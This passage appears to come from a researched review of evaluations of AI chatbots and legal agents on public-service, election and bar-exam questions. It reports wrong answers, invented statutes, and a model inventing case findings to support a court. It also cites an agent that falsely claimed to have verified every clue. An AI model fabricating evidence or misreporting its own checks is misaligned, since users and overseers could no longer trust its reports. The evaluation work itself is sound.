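The lawyer most often criticized the answers for not telling parents to seek legal help. That would often be good advice, but it cannot replace correct information about deadlines and hearings. Georgia Appleseed provides legal services to about 300 families a year, while schools in the state suspend or expel more than 130,000 students.

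A chatbot can suggest too many claims. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a tenant who came to a University of Sussex housing clinic with nine AI-suggested grounds for a case against her landlord, including noise, missing safety certificates and the removal of furniture. Only the ground concerning her deposit was feasible.

Bouzekrai, a law student, does not explain why the other eight claims failed. The dispute went back to 2022, so some may have lacked evidence or come too late, and others may never have fitted the facts. One client's experience can't show how often this happens, and it counts partly in the chatbot's favor, because the tenant might not otherwise have known that she had a claim over the deposit. But the advice had led her to expect more than the law was likely to give her.

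### Chatbots that almost always answer

The charity's question came from a much larger test of how well models answer questions about British public services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to generate 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the UK government's website. They based the wording on online forum posts to make the questions sound natural. Seven models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, answered 7,355 questions. Four OpenAI models, including ChatGPT 5.2, answered a sample of 500.

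A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a type of average that stays closer to the lower number. Precision is the share of claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. If the expected answer contains 10 facts and a chatbot makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 1, and the score is about 0.86.

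Most answers scored well, but a minority scored so badly that they pulled the means below the medians. Median scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, and means from 0.75 to 0.87. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 and a mean of 0.81.

The Open Data Institute gives examples of serious errors. Llama 3.1 8B stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order, which could lead a parent to spend money needlessly. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, but the grant isn't available there. GPT-OSS-20B stated that the child must have died for someone to qualify for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died.

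The models almost never declined to answer, with refusal rates of 0% to 1.4% when the prompt contained no examples. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the chatbots rarely admitted not knowing, and that they attempted an answer even when it was incomplete or wrong.

A low refusal rate is not a fault in itself, because every question came from a page that should contain the answer, and a perfect chatbot would never have declined. But the models also gave some badly wrong answers, which a user could not tell from the good ones. The scoring also gives no credit for asking the user for a missing fact. A chatbot that asked the charity about its legal form and waited for a reply would have earned nothing for that question.

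The scores are probably also too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku made on average almost 17 more claims than the expected answer contained, yet its mean score was 0.87. Even with perfect recall, that score requires average precision of at least 77%. The expected answers average only about 500 characters (some 80 words), which could hardly support that many claims. The small model that checked the answers must have accepted many claims that the expected answers do not contain, although Majithia and colleagues report that it agreed well with human reviewers on a sample.

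The Open Data Institute also states that the models became less accurate when given examples to follow, but the published scores barely support this. With three examples in the prompt, the average across the 11 models fell from 0.813 to 0.810, and five of the models improved.

### Local rules and official chatbots

New York City launched a chatbot in fall 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. In 2024, reporters from the news organizations The Markup and THE CITY found that some of its answers would lead businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, said shops could refuse cash, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

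Two of these answers would have been right in parts of the United States. Federal law doesn't require shops to accept cash or generally forbid landlords to refuse vouchers, but New York City's rules are stricter. The chatbot may have applied the general US rule and missed the local exception. That wouldn't explain its answer about tips, because federal law also bars employers from keeping tips.

The city's name on the website gave these answers an authority that a general chatbot would lack. At a panel, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, had mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city still kept its own chatbot online after the errors became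 public.

New York City officials improved some of the chatbot's answers, apparently restricted the questions it would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal advice. Business owners had come to the site to learn the rules, so even with that warning they could not tell which answers to distrust. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and proposed ending it to save money. The city had taken it down by February 4.

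The British government launched a chatbot in 2026, after testing it with the UK's AI Security Institute. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) mentions complaints by Dan Neidle, a tax expert, about misleading answers on capital gains tax and who qualifies for tax-free childcare. These individual examples do not give an error rate.

American voting rules are even easier to get wrong, because they vary by state and county and change between elections. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* warns that an answer for the wrong state or year can cause a voter to miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. A person who asks "When do I have to register?" may not mention their state or the type of election.

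Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that studies disinformation, tested chatbots on questions about voting. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports problems in 29% of responses to its generic English prompts. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. ISD counts only the outdated and inaccurate responses, 12% in all, as potentially misleading enough to affect someone's ability to vote. That figure may be too low, because incomplete answers can also mislead, as the broadband answers did by leaving out a condition.

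In two responses, Meta's Muse Spark model gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, one day late. Election Day was November 4 in 2025, so the model may have combined the old date with the new year. A voter who relied on that date would have arrived after the polls closed.

A wrong answer does less harm if it directs the voter to a reliable source. But the States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI responses from fall 2025 and winter 2026 and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

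One remedy is to supply the model with current official information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now uses data from Democracy Works, an organization that works with state and local officials to compile voting rules and track changes to them. This should reduce outdated answers, but ChatGPT still has to find out where the voter lives.

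## Exam answers marked by legal experts

People who ask a chatbot for legal advice often leave out relevant facts. Exam questions include most of these facts, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from faulty legal analysis. Expert markers can also grade an answer's writing and legal content separately, and the two grades can differ widely.

### A polished judgment with the wrong law

Poland's National Board of Appeal decides disputes over public contracts, and its members qualify by exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. The models took it after the real candidates had finished, with the same time limits, and the researchers did not see the questions in advance.

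Candidates first answer 50 multiple-choice questions on public procurement and related law. They then have two hours to write a judgment based on a case description. Each part is worth 100 points, and a final interview, which the models did not take, is worth 30. A judgment passes if it scores at least 50 points and contains no "cardinal" error. Karp and colleagues give no pass mark for the multiple-choice test, but the examiners expected more than 90%.

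GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the test and Bielik 70%. Claude's system was too slow to submit more than 30 answers, of which 20 were right, so it scored 40%. All three models failed the written part:

| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
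| Logical flow | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |

GPT-4.1 earned 25 of the 30 points for construction and language but only 5 of the 60 for provisions and facts. One examiner remarked that its judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A language model used as a grader gave all three scripts at least 85 points. Bielik got only 3 out of 10 for language, and the examiners found the legal terminology of the other two models imprecise, so Karp and colleagues go too far in describing the models' language as exceptionally good.

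The dispute was about a bidder's incomplete document. According to the official solution, Article 107(2) of Poland's Public Procurement Law required the contracting authority to ask for the missing material. Article 107(3) prohibits bidders from supplementing documents in some cases, but under the official solution it did not apply here, because the document had no direct bearing on the criteria for evaluating the bids. The examiners found that Claude had misinterpreted Article 107(3), and that Bielik had confused the prohibition with the separate question of whether the bid met the requirements. GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case did not raise and quoted rulings of little relevance. The answers also cited provisions that do not exist.

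Search software built by the researchers contributed to these errors. It searched rulings and legal commentary, which the human candidates could not consult, but it matched passages largely by wording. It therefore sometimes returned provisions from unrelated statutes that used similar vocabulary. Better search might have earned the models some of the 30 points for legal provisions.

The software also assumed that the bidder had met a formal requirement, such as attaching a power of attorney, if the case description did not mention it. If the description showed that the bidder had not met a requirement, the software wrote that the bidder had corrected the problem in time, unless the description clearly stated otherwise. The researchers had written these sentences in advance, so a judgment could include a procedural step that never happened, even if no model had invented it.

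### What supplying the statutes changed

A model may cite the wrong law because it doesn't know the right provision, or it may know the provision and fail to apply it. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, ran an experiment that helps to separate the two. They gave 21 essay questions from the 2021–2023 exams to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3 Opus under three conditions:

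- **Zero-shot:** the model received only the exam question and basic instructions.
- **Few-shot:** it also received earlier exam questions with sample answers.
- **Few-shot with law:** it received the questions and sample answers, plus the text of the relevant statutes, which a legally trained author had selected by hand.

This produced 189 answers. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty marked them, one for each subject. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, just above the 25 points a candidate needs to avoid failing the real exam outright. Only 27 answers reached 42 points, the bottom of the "adequate" range.

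The experts could add comments and did so for 104 answers. Choi and colleagues counted how often the comments mentioned particular faults:

| Fault mentioned | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot with law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable format, such as bullet fragments | 10 of 36 (28%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Missing or wrong statutes | Not reported | 11 of 32 (34%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Weak application to the facts | 13 of 36 (36%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |

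Each addition mainly reduced the fault it directly addressed. The sample answers showed the models what an exam script looks like, and complaints about format nearly disappeared. Supplying the statutes halved the complaints about statutes. Complaints about application stayed near 30% even with the statutes supplied, which suggests that not knowing the statutes was not the main reason the models applied the law badly.

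The contrast therefore suggests that the errors have at least two sources. A model may lack information about which provision governs or what it contains, or it may fail to match the provision's conditions to the facts. In the appeal-deadline example, a model given the full text of Rule 4 could still fail to identify the Department of Veterans Affairs as a federal agency.

The comment counts are too small to prove this by themselves. In a simple statistical test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 11 of 32 and 6 of 36 roughly one time in ten. The experts also chose which answers to comment on, so an answer without a comment may have had the same faults.

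A separate check of citations gives firmer evidence that the statutes helped. A law graduate examined all 3,016 mentions of statutes and court decisions in the 189 answers. A mention counted as a hallucination if the named source did not match a real one, or if a quotation contradicted the source. Across the three models, hallucinations made up 29% of mentions in the zero-shot condition, 24% with sample answers and 15% with the statutes added. But adding the statutes raised the average score by only about 3 points, from 25.5 to 28.4. Most of the increase came from Claude 3 Opus, which gained almost 7 points, while each of the others gained about 1.

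Some of the models' apparent weakness in applying the law may still come from missing knowledge. The third condition supplied statutes but no court decisions, and good answers often need them to explain what a statutory requirement means. About 67% of the models' mentions of court decisions were false, compared with 15% of their mentions of statutes. A fourth condition that also supplied the relevant decisions would have shown how much of the problem remained.

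A low rate of false citations is also a weak indicator of answer quality. In the zero-shot condition, 12% of GPT-4o's mentions of legal sources were false, against 35% of o3's, yet o3 scored almost twice as high. It mentioned about 32 sources per answer, while GPT-4o mentioned about 5. GPT-4o avoided many citation errors by citing little law, which is a weakness in an exam that tests the ability to apply it.

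### Invented findings in a malpractice case

*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models and model settings on exam questions and on tasks from real cases. The exam part has 861 questions from the United States, China, Britain and Australia. The case part has 276 tasks based on 56 Chinese judgments. Each task describes the facts of an anonymized case and asks the model to write two paragraphs supporting or opposing the court's treatment of one issue. The model may not search for material or add facts, and it has to choose the legal authorities itself.

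OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked each case answer from 0 to 4 on three criteria. Converted to a 100-point scale, the answers averaged 67 for citing authority that fits the issue, 79 for staying within the facts and instructions, and 73 for reaching a conclusion that follows from the law and facts. By this measure, the models were somewhat better at constructing arguments than at choosing authority for them. Two lawyers who marked answers to ten of the tasks also gave lower average scores for authority, but with so few tasks, the difference could be chance.

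One task came from a medical malpractice suit. The court had relied on an expert appraisal of the treatment, and the patient's side had called the appraisal unfair and asked for a new one. The court refused, and the task was to defend that refusal. Under Article 40 of the Chinese Supreme People's Court's rules on civil evidence, a party who disagrees with an appraisal can get a new one only on a recognized ground, such as serious procedural illegality or an opinion that clearly lacks a sufficient basis.

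Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model, got 4 out of 4 for citing relevant authority. Its answer then said that a qualified institution had carried out the appraisal with "complete procedures and sufficient basis", reviewing all the outpatient and emergency records and the electrocardiograms, and analyzing the treatment, the risk warnings and the cause of the harm item by item. The task had not supplied these details, and its instructions prohibited adding any.

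This is gap-filling with invented details that match what the rule requires. Complete procedures would rule out serious illegality, and a sufficient basis would rule out the other ground, so these invented findings would make the court right. ChatGPT did much the same for the mother in Georgia when it treated her son's disability as obvious.

The answer could have defended the court without inventing anything, by arguing that the patient's side had only disagreed with the result and that the supplied facts showed neither serious illegality nor a clear lack of basis. This argument is weaker than one based on a thorough appraisal, but the supplied facts support it.

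The marker gave the answer 1 out of 4 for staying within the facts and 3 out of 4 for its argument. The answer's average score was 67 out of 100, only 6 points below the mean for all case answers. A reader who saw only this average would have no reason to suspect that the answer contained invented evidence. Finding it requires comparing the answer with the case file, because checking the citation would not reveal it.

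Errors this serious were probably uncommon in the test. Under the marking rules, an answer with serious fabrication can score at most 1 point on the second criterion. GPT-5.5 gave 688 of the 7,728 case answers (8.9%) a 0 or 1 on it, some of them for other reasons, such as arguing the wrong side. By its marks, at most about 9% of the answers contained serious fabrication. This figure is rough, because when the researchers had 200 answers marked five times on this criterion, all five marks agreed for only 45% of them.

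Stronger models also did much better on this criterion. Qwen3 235B averaged 69 out of 100 for staying within the facts and instructions, while GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting averaged 99. The GPT-5.5 score calls for some caution because the model was marking its own answers, though it was not told which model had written them.

### Do exam scores predict performance on cases?

A model can pass one part of a legal exam without being able to write a sound analysis. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) describes a trained model that exceeded the official passing score on Japanese bar questions that ask candidates to judge several propositions together. Judging a given proposition is easier than finding the issues in a long story and building an argument.

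Han and colleagues found that models with higher exam scores also tended to have higher case scores (a correlation of 0.817 across the 28 models and settings). But this figure depends quite heavily on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which came last by a wide margin on both parts. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.72.

GPT-5.5 also marked both parts, and its case marks are less reliable than its exam marks. Its exam marks had a correlation of 0.91 with human reviewers' marks. On 280 case answers, the correlation with the average of two lawyers' marks was only 0.31. With human marks alone, the correlation between exam and case results is about 0.70, or 0.56 without Llama 3.1 8B. The human marks cover only 80 exam questions and ten case tasks, so these figures are less precise, but they suggest that exam results transfer less well to cases than the correlation of 0.817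 implies.

xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exam questions, but Grok 4.5 was 10 points ahead on the automatically scored cases. On the ten tasks that the lawyers marked, it was ahead by only 2 points. The exam scores would not help someone choose between the two models for legal work, and the automatic case scores might exaggerate the difference between them.

### How far to trust the examiners

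Expert markers often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on legal marking, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts. The highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. The markers had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The review also cites evidence that longer answers and answers with more legal jargon get higher grades, so even experts may give some credit for legal-sounding writing.

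In the Japanese study, each subject had a single marker. A strict marker could have lowered all the scores in a subject, so the average of 25.6 is a poor basis for comparison with human candidates. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because the same person marked all three versions of each answer.

The Polish examiners knew they were marking AI answers. Karp and colleagues had planned a blind assessment, but legal restrictions on disclosing the exam questions prevented it. The examiners said knowing this had not influenced their marking because the scripts were so much worse than those of human candidates. They may be right, but they could have been biased without realizing it.

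To test how an AI label affects ratings of legal documents, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in the Czech study *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate two short acknowledgments of debt. People had written both documents, but each participant saw one labeled as human work and the other as AI-generated. The average rating for correctness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Among the lawyers alone, the averages were 4.55 and 4.24.

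The overall difference is 12% of the scale. As a very rough guide, adding 12 points to GPT-4.1's Polish score would bring it to 49, one short of the pass mark, and adding the lawyers' smaller difference would bring it to 45. Its cardinal errors would still have disqualified it. Bias is also unlikely to explain the zeros in legal provisions, because the examiners identified specific articles that the models had misused or made up. The label affected ratings of the Czech documents, which were legally sound and had no serious errors.

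A stronger reason for caution is that the models in the Polish and Japanese studies are now old. OpenAI and Anthropic released theirs between early 2024 and mid-2025. The low scores show how those models failed, but they are not a reliable guide to how often current models fail.

A Thai experiment with newer models also avoided the label problem. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) mixed answers from eight models with those of 42 people preparing for the Thai bar. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet, and the examiners did not know that any machines were taking part. On three essay questions worth 30 points in total, the models averaged 13.12 and the people 12.04. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. Three of the eight models and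 15 of the 42 people reached the conventional pass mark of 15.

The examiners marked blind but still disagreed. Three of the answers that all three examiners marked reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive provision, an exception that protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the others gave them 6 to 8. The official marking rules do not specify how serious such an omission is. A zero for legal provisions may therefore depend partly on how strict an examiner is about citing the right article. The Polish scripts, however, had worse problems than omissions.

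The newer models did worst on a question about partnerships. Candidates had to distinguish the rules on how partners manage the business among themselves from the rules on what they owe to outsiders, and apply the second set. Answers that cited only one set lost most of their marks. The eight models averaged 3.0 points out of 10, below the human average of 3.86. Three scored 0 or 1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.

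## Right answers reached by wrong legal reasoning

Many legal questions, such as whether an appeal is in time, have only two possible answers, so faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right one. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs that they have 60 days to appeal because they have no lawyer. The 60-day period is correct because the department is a federal agency, but the rule about lawyers is invented. If the person later loses a case against a private company and relies on that rule, they could file 30 days late.

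A test that scores only conclusions would count the first answer as a success. Courts also need the reasoning itself to be sound. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) points out that public trust in an AI system that assists judges depends partly on whether it cites real provisions and draws valid inferences from them.

### Checking each step

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, used 175 multiple-choice questions from a study guide to US civil procedure. Each question comes with an explanation of the relevant law, so the models did not have to remember the rules. Four students checked by hand four models' step-by-step answers to the same 30 questions, 120 answers in all. They marked all 537 steps and the conclusions against the guide's solutions, taking 30 to 60 minutes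 per answer.

In one question, Marla, who grew up in Montana, moves to Denver, Colorado, for a two-year hairstyling course and rents an apartment for six months. She may stay in Denver afterwards, work elsewhere in the West, or drop out and look for a job, preferably in Denver. The question asks for her domicile, which determines her state citizenship and so affects which lawsuits a federal court can hear. A person's domicile is the latest state where they have lived with the intent to remain indefinitely, meaning without plans to leave at a definite time or after a definite event. Marla has no such plans, so her domicile is Colorado.

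The study has three categories of error for the steps and five for the conclusion. In the table, the examples about the lease and the length of the course paraphrase models' answers, and the others are invented.

| Category | Example from Marla's case |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the law or the situation | Her six-month lease shows that she does not intend to stay. |
| Irrelevant premise | Her parents are paying for the course. |
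| Factual hallucination | She has a job waiting in Montana. |
| Wrong conclusion from false premises | Montana, because of the short lease. |
| Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises | Montana, because a domicile lasts until a person acquires a new one. |
| Right conclusion from false premises | Colorado, because she intends to stay for the length of her course. |
| Right conclusion from incomplete premises | Colorado, because she lives there. |
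| Right conclusion with hallucinated content | Option D, but with a reason that option D does not contain. |

Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave the answer about the length of the course. Its reason is wrong because a stay with a fixed end does not create a domicile. The explanation supplied with the question mentions an actor from Hawaii who takes a one-year job in California and remains domiciled in Hawaii, but Mistral's reasoning would make California the actor's domicile.

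Another right answer concerned removal, the transfer of a case from state court to federal court. A California company sued Pollux, also from California, in state court for breach of contract, and Pollux raised a defense under federal patent law. Pollux cannot remove the case because the company's claim arises under state law. The model concluded correctly that Pollux could not remove the case, but its reason was that the company had filed in state court. Every removed case starts in state court, so this reasoning would rule out all removal. The student's note correctly identifies the mistake but makes a minor error in calling the contract claim a tort.

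### Soundness and correctness

Mishra and colleagues measure soundness as the share of steps before the conclusion that contain no error. Correctness is 1 if every step and the conclusion are right, and 0 otherwise. Mistral's answer about Marla had five steps before the conclusion, one of them faulty, so its soundness is 0.8 and its correctness is 0, although it chose the right option.

To cover all 175 questions, the researchers had GPT-4o check the steps. The last column below follows from the accuracy and correctness scores.

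| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 37% | 13% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 45% | 14% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 42% | 22% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 73% | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 45% | 40% |

Soundness can be high while correctness is low because many steps only repeat the question or the supplied law. Errors tend to occur in the few steps that draw a new inference.

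The figures in the last column are probably too high. The students' marks put the share of right answers with a flaw at 27% or 31%, depending on which of the study's two summaries is used. GPT-4o's marks put it at 54% for the same four models on the full set of questions. The 30 questions checked by hand may have been easier to reason about, but GPT-4o was also too strict. It found fault with 4 of the 16 GPT-4 Turbo answers that the students considered flawless. It also marked the statement that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous" as a misinterpretation, although the researchers describe her plans as ambiguous.

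The researchers then tested whether warning the models would help by adding descriptions of these common errors to the prompts for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, using four prompting techniques with each model. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons, by at most 4 points, or about seven questions. It fell by 1 to 2 points in the other two, both with Gemini.

This is weak evidence that the warning helped. With ordinary step-by-step prompting and no warning, Llama scored 54% in this experiment but 45% in the main test, perhaps because the researchers used a different version of the model. That gap is twice the largest gain from the warning. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it cannot show whether the models reasoned better or just chose the right option more often.

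### Twenty-seven ways for a legal agent to fail

The models in that study are now old, and they answered without tools. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested legal agents, which are language models that plan steps and call tools such as a statute search before they answer. The benchmark has 3,414 items on Chinese law, drawn from existing tests and recent national judicial exams. Of these, 1,872 have a fixed answer, and 1,542 call for open-ended answers such as legal advice or case analysis.

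Fifteen of the 18 configurations combined one of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one of three ways of organizing the work. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, Plan-and-Execute starts with a written plan, and LawThinker adds a phase for checking the sources it has found. The other three configurations were versions of LRAS, a model trained to search for legal material.

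The classification has two layers. The substantive layer has 19 subclasses of errors about the law or the facts, grouped under authority, doctrine, procedural law and application to the facts. The process layer has eight subclasses of errors in planning, reasoning, memory and tool use. One run can contain errors from both layers.

Three of the substantive subclasses closely match errors described earlier:

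- Exception omission means leaving out an exception, defense or condition that decides the case, such as ignoring force majeure (an event beyond a party's control) when discussing liability for a broken contract. This is a form of overextension.
- Hierarchy error means confusing the rank or territorial reach of legal sources, for example by letting a local regulation override a national statute. This gives the regulation unearned authority.
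- Fact fabrication means adding a fact that the question does not contain, such as stating that a couple "divorced by agreement" when nothing suggests it. This is gap-filling.

Premature closure is an error in the process layer. For example, an agent might settle on a criminal charge before taking in all the facts, then cite only the provisions that support it. This counts as premature closure only if the agent never seriously considers an alternative and its reasoning merely defends the choice. An answer can state its conclusion first if it then analyzes every option.

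### Measuring frequency and density

Hallucination frequency is the share of runs with at least one error from any subclass. Hallucination density is the number of error subclasses found in a run divided by the number that apply to the question, averaged over all runs. Zhou and colleagues calculate it separately for each layer.

The instructions for preparing the checklists include an example. A company has barred Xiao Zhang, a salesperson, from signing contracts worth more than 500,000 yuan. Zhang signs one for 1 million yuan in the company's name and stamps it with the official seal. The client had asked the finance department about Zhang, which confirmed Zhang's position without mentioning the limit. The contract binds the company under Article 172 of China's Civil Code because the client had reason to believe Zhang had the authority to sign.

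Suppose a model answered, "The contract binds the company under Article 171, because the finance department confirmed that Zhang could sign contracts of any size." The conclusion is right, but the answer misapplies Article 171, which deals with ordinary unauthorized agency, and fabricates the finance department's confirmation.

Under the checklist, 12 of the 19 substantive subclasses apply to this question. If the judge finds no other errors, the substantive density is 2/12, or 17%. One passage in the paper describes the divisor as all the categories in the layer, which would give 2/19, or 11%. The frequency for this single run is 100%, and would still be 100% with ten errors. If a second answer to the same question were flawless, the average frequency would be 50% and the average density 8%.

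The table shows six of the 18 configurations, including the ones with the lowest and highest overall frequency.

| Configuration | Any error | Substantive error | Process error | Substantive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% | 27.9% |
| LRAS 14B | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% | 31.1% |
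| Qwen3.6 27B, ReAct | 91.6% | 87.5% | 74.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LawThinker | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 35.5% |

Even the best configuration made at least one error in 89% of its runs. Substantive errors occurred in nearly every analysis of a case or judgment, compared with about 82% of answers to questions of legal knowledge. Answer length may explain part of this difference.

For the objective questions, Zhou and colleagues also found that an average of 68% of right answers contained a substantive error, ranging from 61% for GPT-5.4 with ReAct to 78% for Qwen3.5 9B with LawThinker. Process errors occurred in 37% of right answers on average, but the range was far wider, from 7% to 85%.

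### How far to trust the 89% and the 68%

Neither figure is representative of ordinary legal work, because the researchers kept a closed-ended question only if six other models each failed it in all four attempts.

Hard questions also raise the share of right answers that are lucky guesses. On 100 questions with four options each, an agent that knows 20 of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 40 right, half of them by luck. An agent that knows 80 will get about 85 right, only about 6% of them by luck. A much larger share of the same agent's right answers could therefore rest on faulty reasoning on this benchmark than on an ordinary exam.

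The filter may also have selected questions whose answer key is wrong, since good models will tend to "fail" those every time. In the AI Act contest, the key was doubtful for several of the questions that systems failed most often. Two legal experts checked or wrote the answers for *LexAgentHallu*, but they spent 170 to 250 hours in total, or about three to four and a half minutes per item.

A language model judged the runs, using checklists that another model had drafted and experts had reviewed. Legal experts agreed with 86.9% of the judge's decisions in a sample, but a single false alarm is enough to count a right answer as having flawed reasoning. If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of sound checklist items, independently of each other, 68% of flawless answers with 12 applicable subclasses would appear to contain an error. The true effect is probably smaller, because a judge's mistakes tend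 to cluster in the same answers and some of the disagreements must be errors that the judge missed.

A model judge can also be too lenient toward right answers. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the correct title of an essay but falsely reported that it had independently verified every clue. When given only simple instructions, many of the model judges found no error in the run. If the judge in *LexAgentHallu* was similarly lenient, the 68% figure would be too low.

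Counting a run as a failure after one error is a strict standard, particularly with 27 subclasses of error. Judging by the density figures, most runs probably had more than one. At 28%, a question with 12 applicable substantive subclasses would have about three flagged. But one mistake can lead to several flags, since an agent that confuses two legal concepts may then cite the wrong article and state the wrong consequence.

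The judge's instructions count exception omission only if it makes the final answer wrong, so a right answer that ignored a relevant exception would pass. If the judge followed these instructions, none of the errors behind the 68% belong to this subclass. But a right answer could be marked down for not mentioning an important fact, even though LRAS's instructions asked for concise answers to multiple-choice questions.

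So neither percentage is a good estimate of how often legal agents make errors in practice. It is still safe to conclude that a right answer to a hard legal question often comes with a false legal or factual statement. In the civil procedure study, the students found such answers by hand, so that evidence doesn't depend on a model judge.

The comparison between configurations is also fairly reliable where the differences are large, since all of them were tested on the same questions with the same kind of judging. With GPT-5.4, using tools more carefully did little to reduce errors about the law. LawThinker had process errors in 46% of runs and ReAct in 60%, but both had substantive errors in about 90%, at similar densities.

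A right answer is still some evidence of sound work. GPT-5.4 with ReAct made substantive errors in 90% of all runs, but in 61% of the runs where it answered an objective task correctly. It made process errors in 60% of all runs and 8% of those correct ones. Part of each gap arises because the figures for all runs include open-ended tasks, which produce more errors.

### Errors that occur together

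Zhou and colleagues use lift to find errors that tend to appear in the same run. For two error subclasses *s* and *t*, lift is *P*(*s* and *t*) / (*P*(*s*) × *P*(*t*)), or how often they occur together divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. A lift of 1 means no association, and a lift above 1 means a run with one error is more likely to contain the other.

Hierarchy errors and doctrinal position confusion had the strongest link between different groups, occurring together 7.07 times as often as expected by chance (a lift of 7.07). Doctrinal position confusion means mixing competing legal theories or switching between positions, as when an answer calls a contract "not yet formed" and later calls it "void". The combination can still be rare with a lift this high. If each error occurred in 2% of runs, both would be expected in 0.04% of runs by chance, and the observed share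 would be about 0.28%.

The two errors may appear together simply because they can occur on the same questions. The researchers instead suggest that both come from a failure to connect the rank of a source with the legal position it supports. The judge can flag each error only on questions where the checklist marks it as applicable, and neither applies to Xiao Zhang's contract, for example. Suppose that both apply to the same 100 of 700 runs and that each occurs independently in 20 of those, so about 4 runs contain both. Calculated over all 700 runs, the number expected by chance is only 0.57, which gives a lift of 7 even though the errors are unrelated. To show a real link, the researchers would have to calculate lift only on questions where both errors can occur.

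The same objection applies to some weaker associations within procedural law. Errors about time limits had a lift of 2.82 with errors about how to appeal, and errors about procedural steps had a lift of 2.59 with errors about procedural outcomes. A direct connection is more plausible here, though, because someone who gets the appeal deadline wrong may also conclude that an appeal is no longer possible.

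### Does bad reasoning lead to wrong outcomes?

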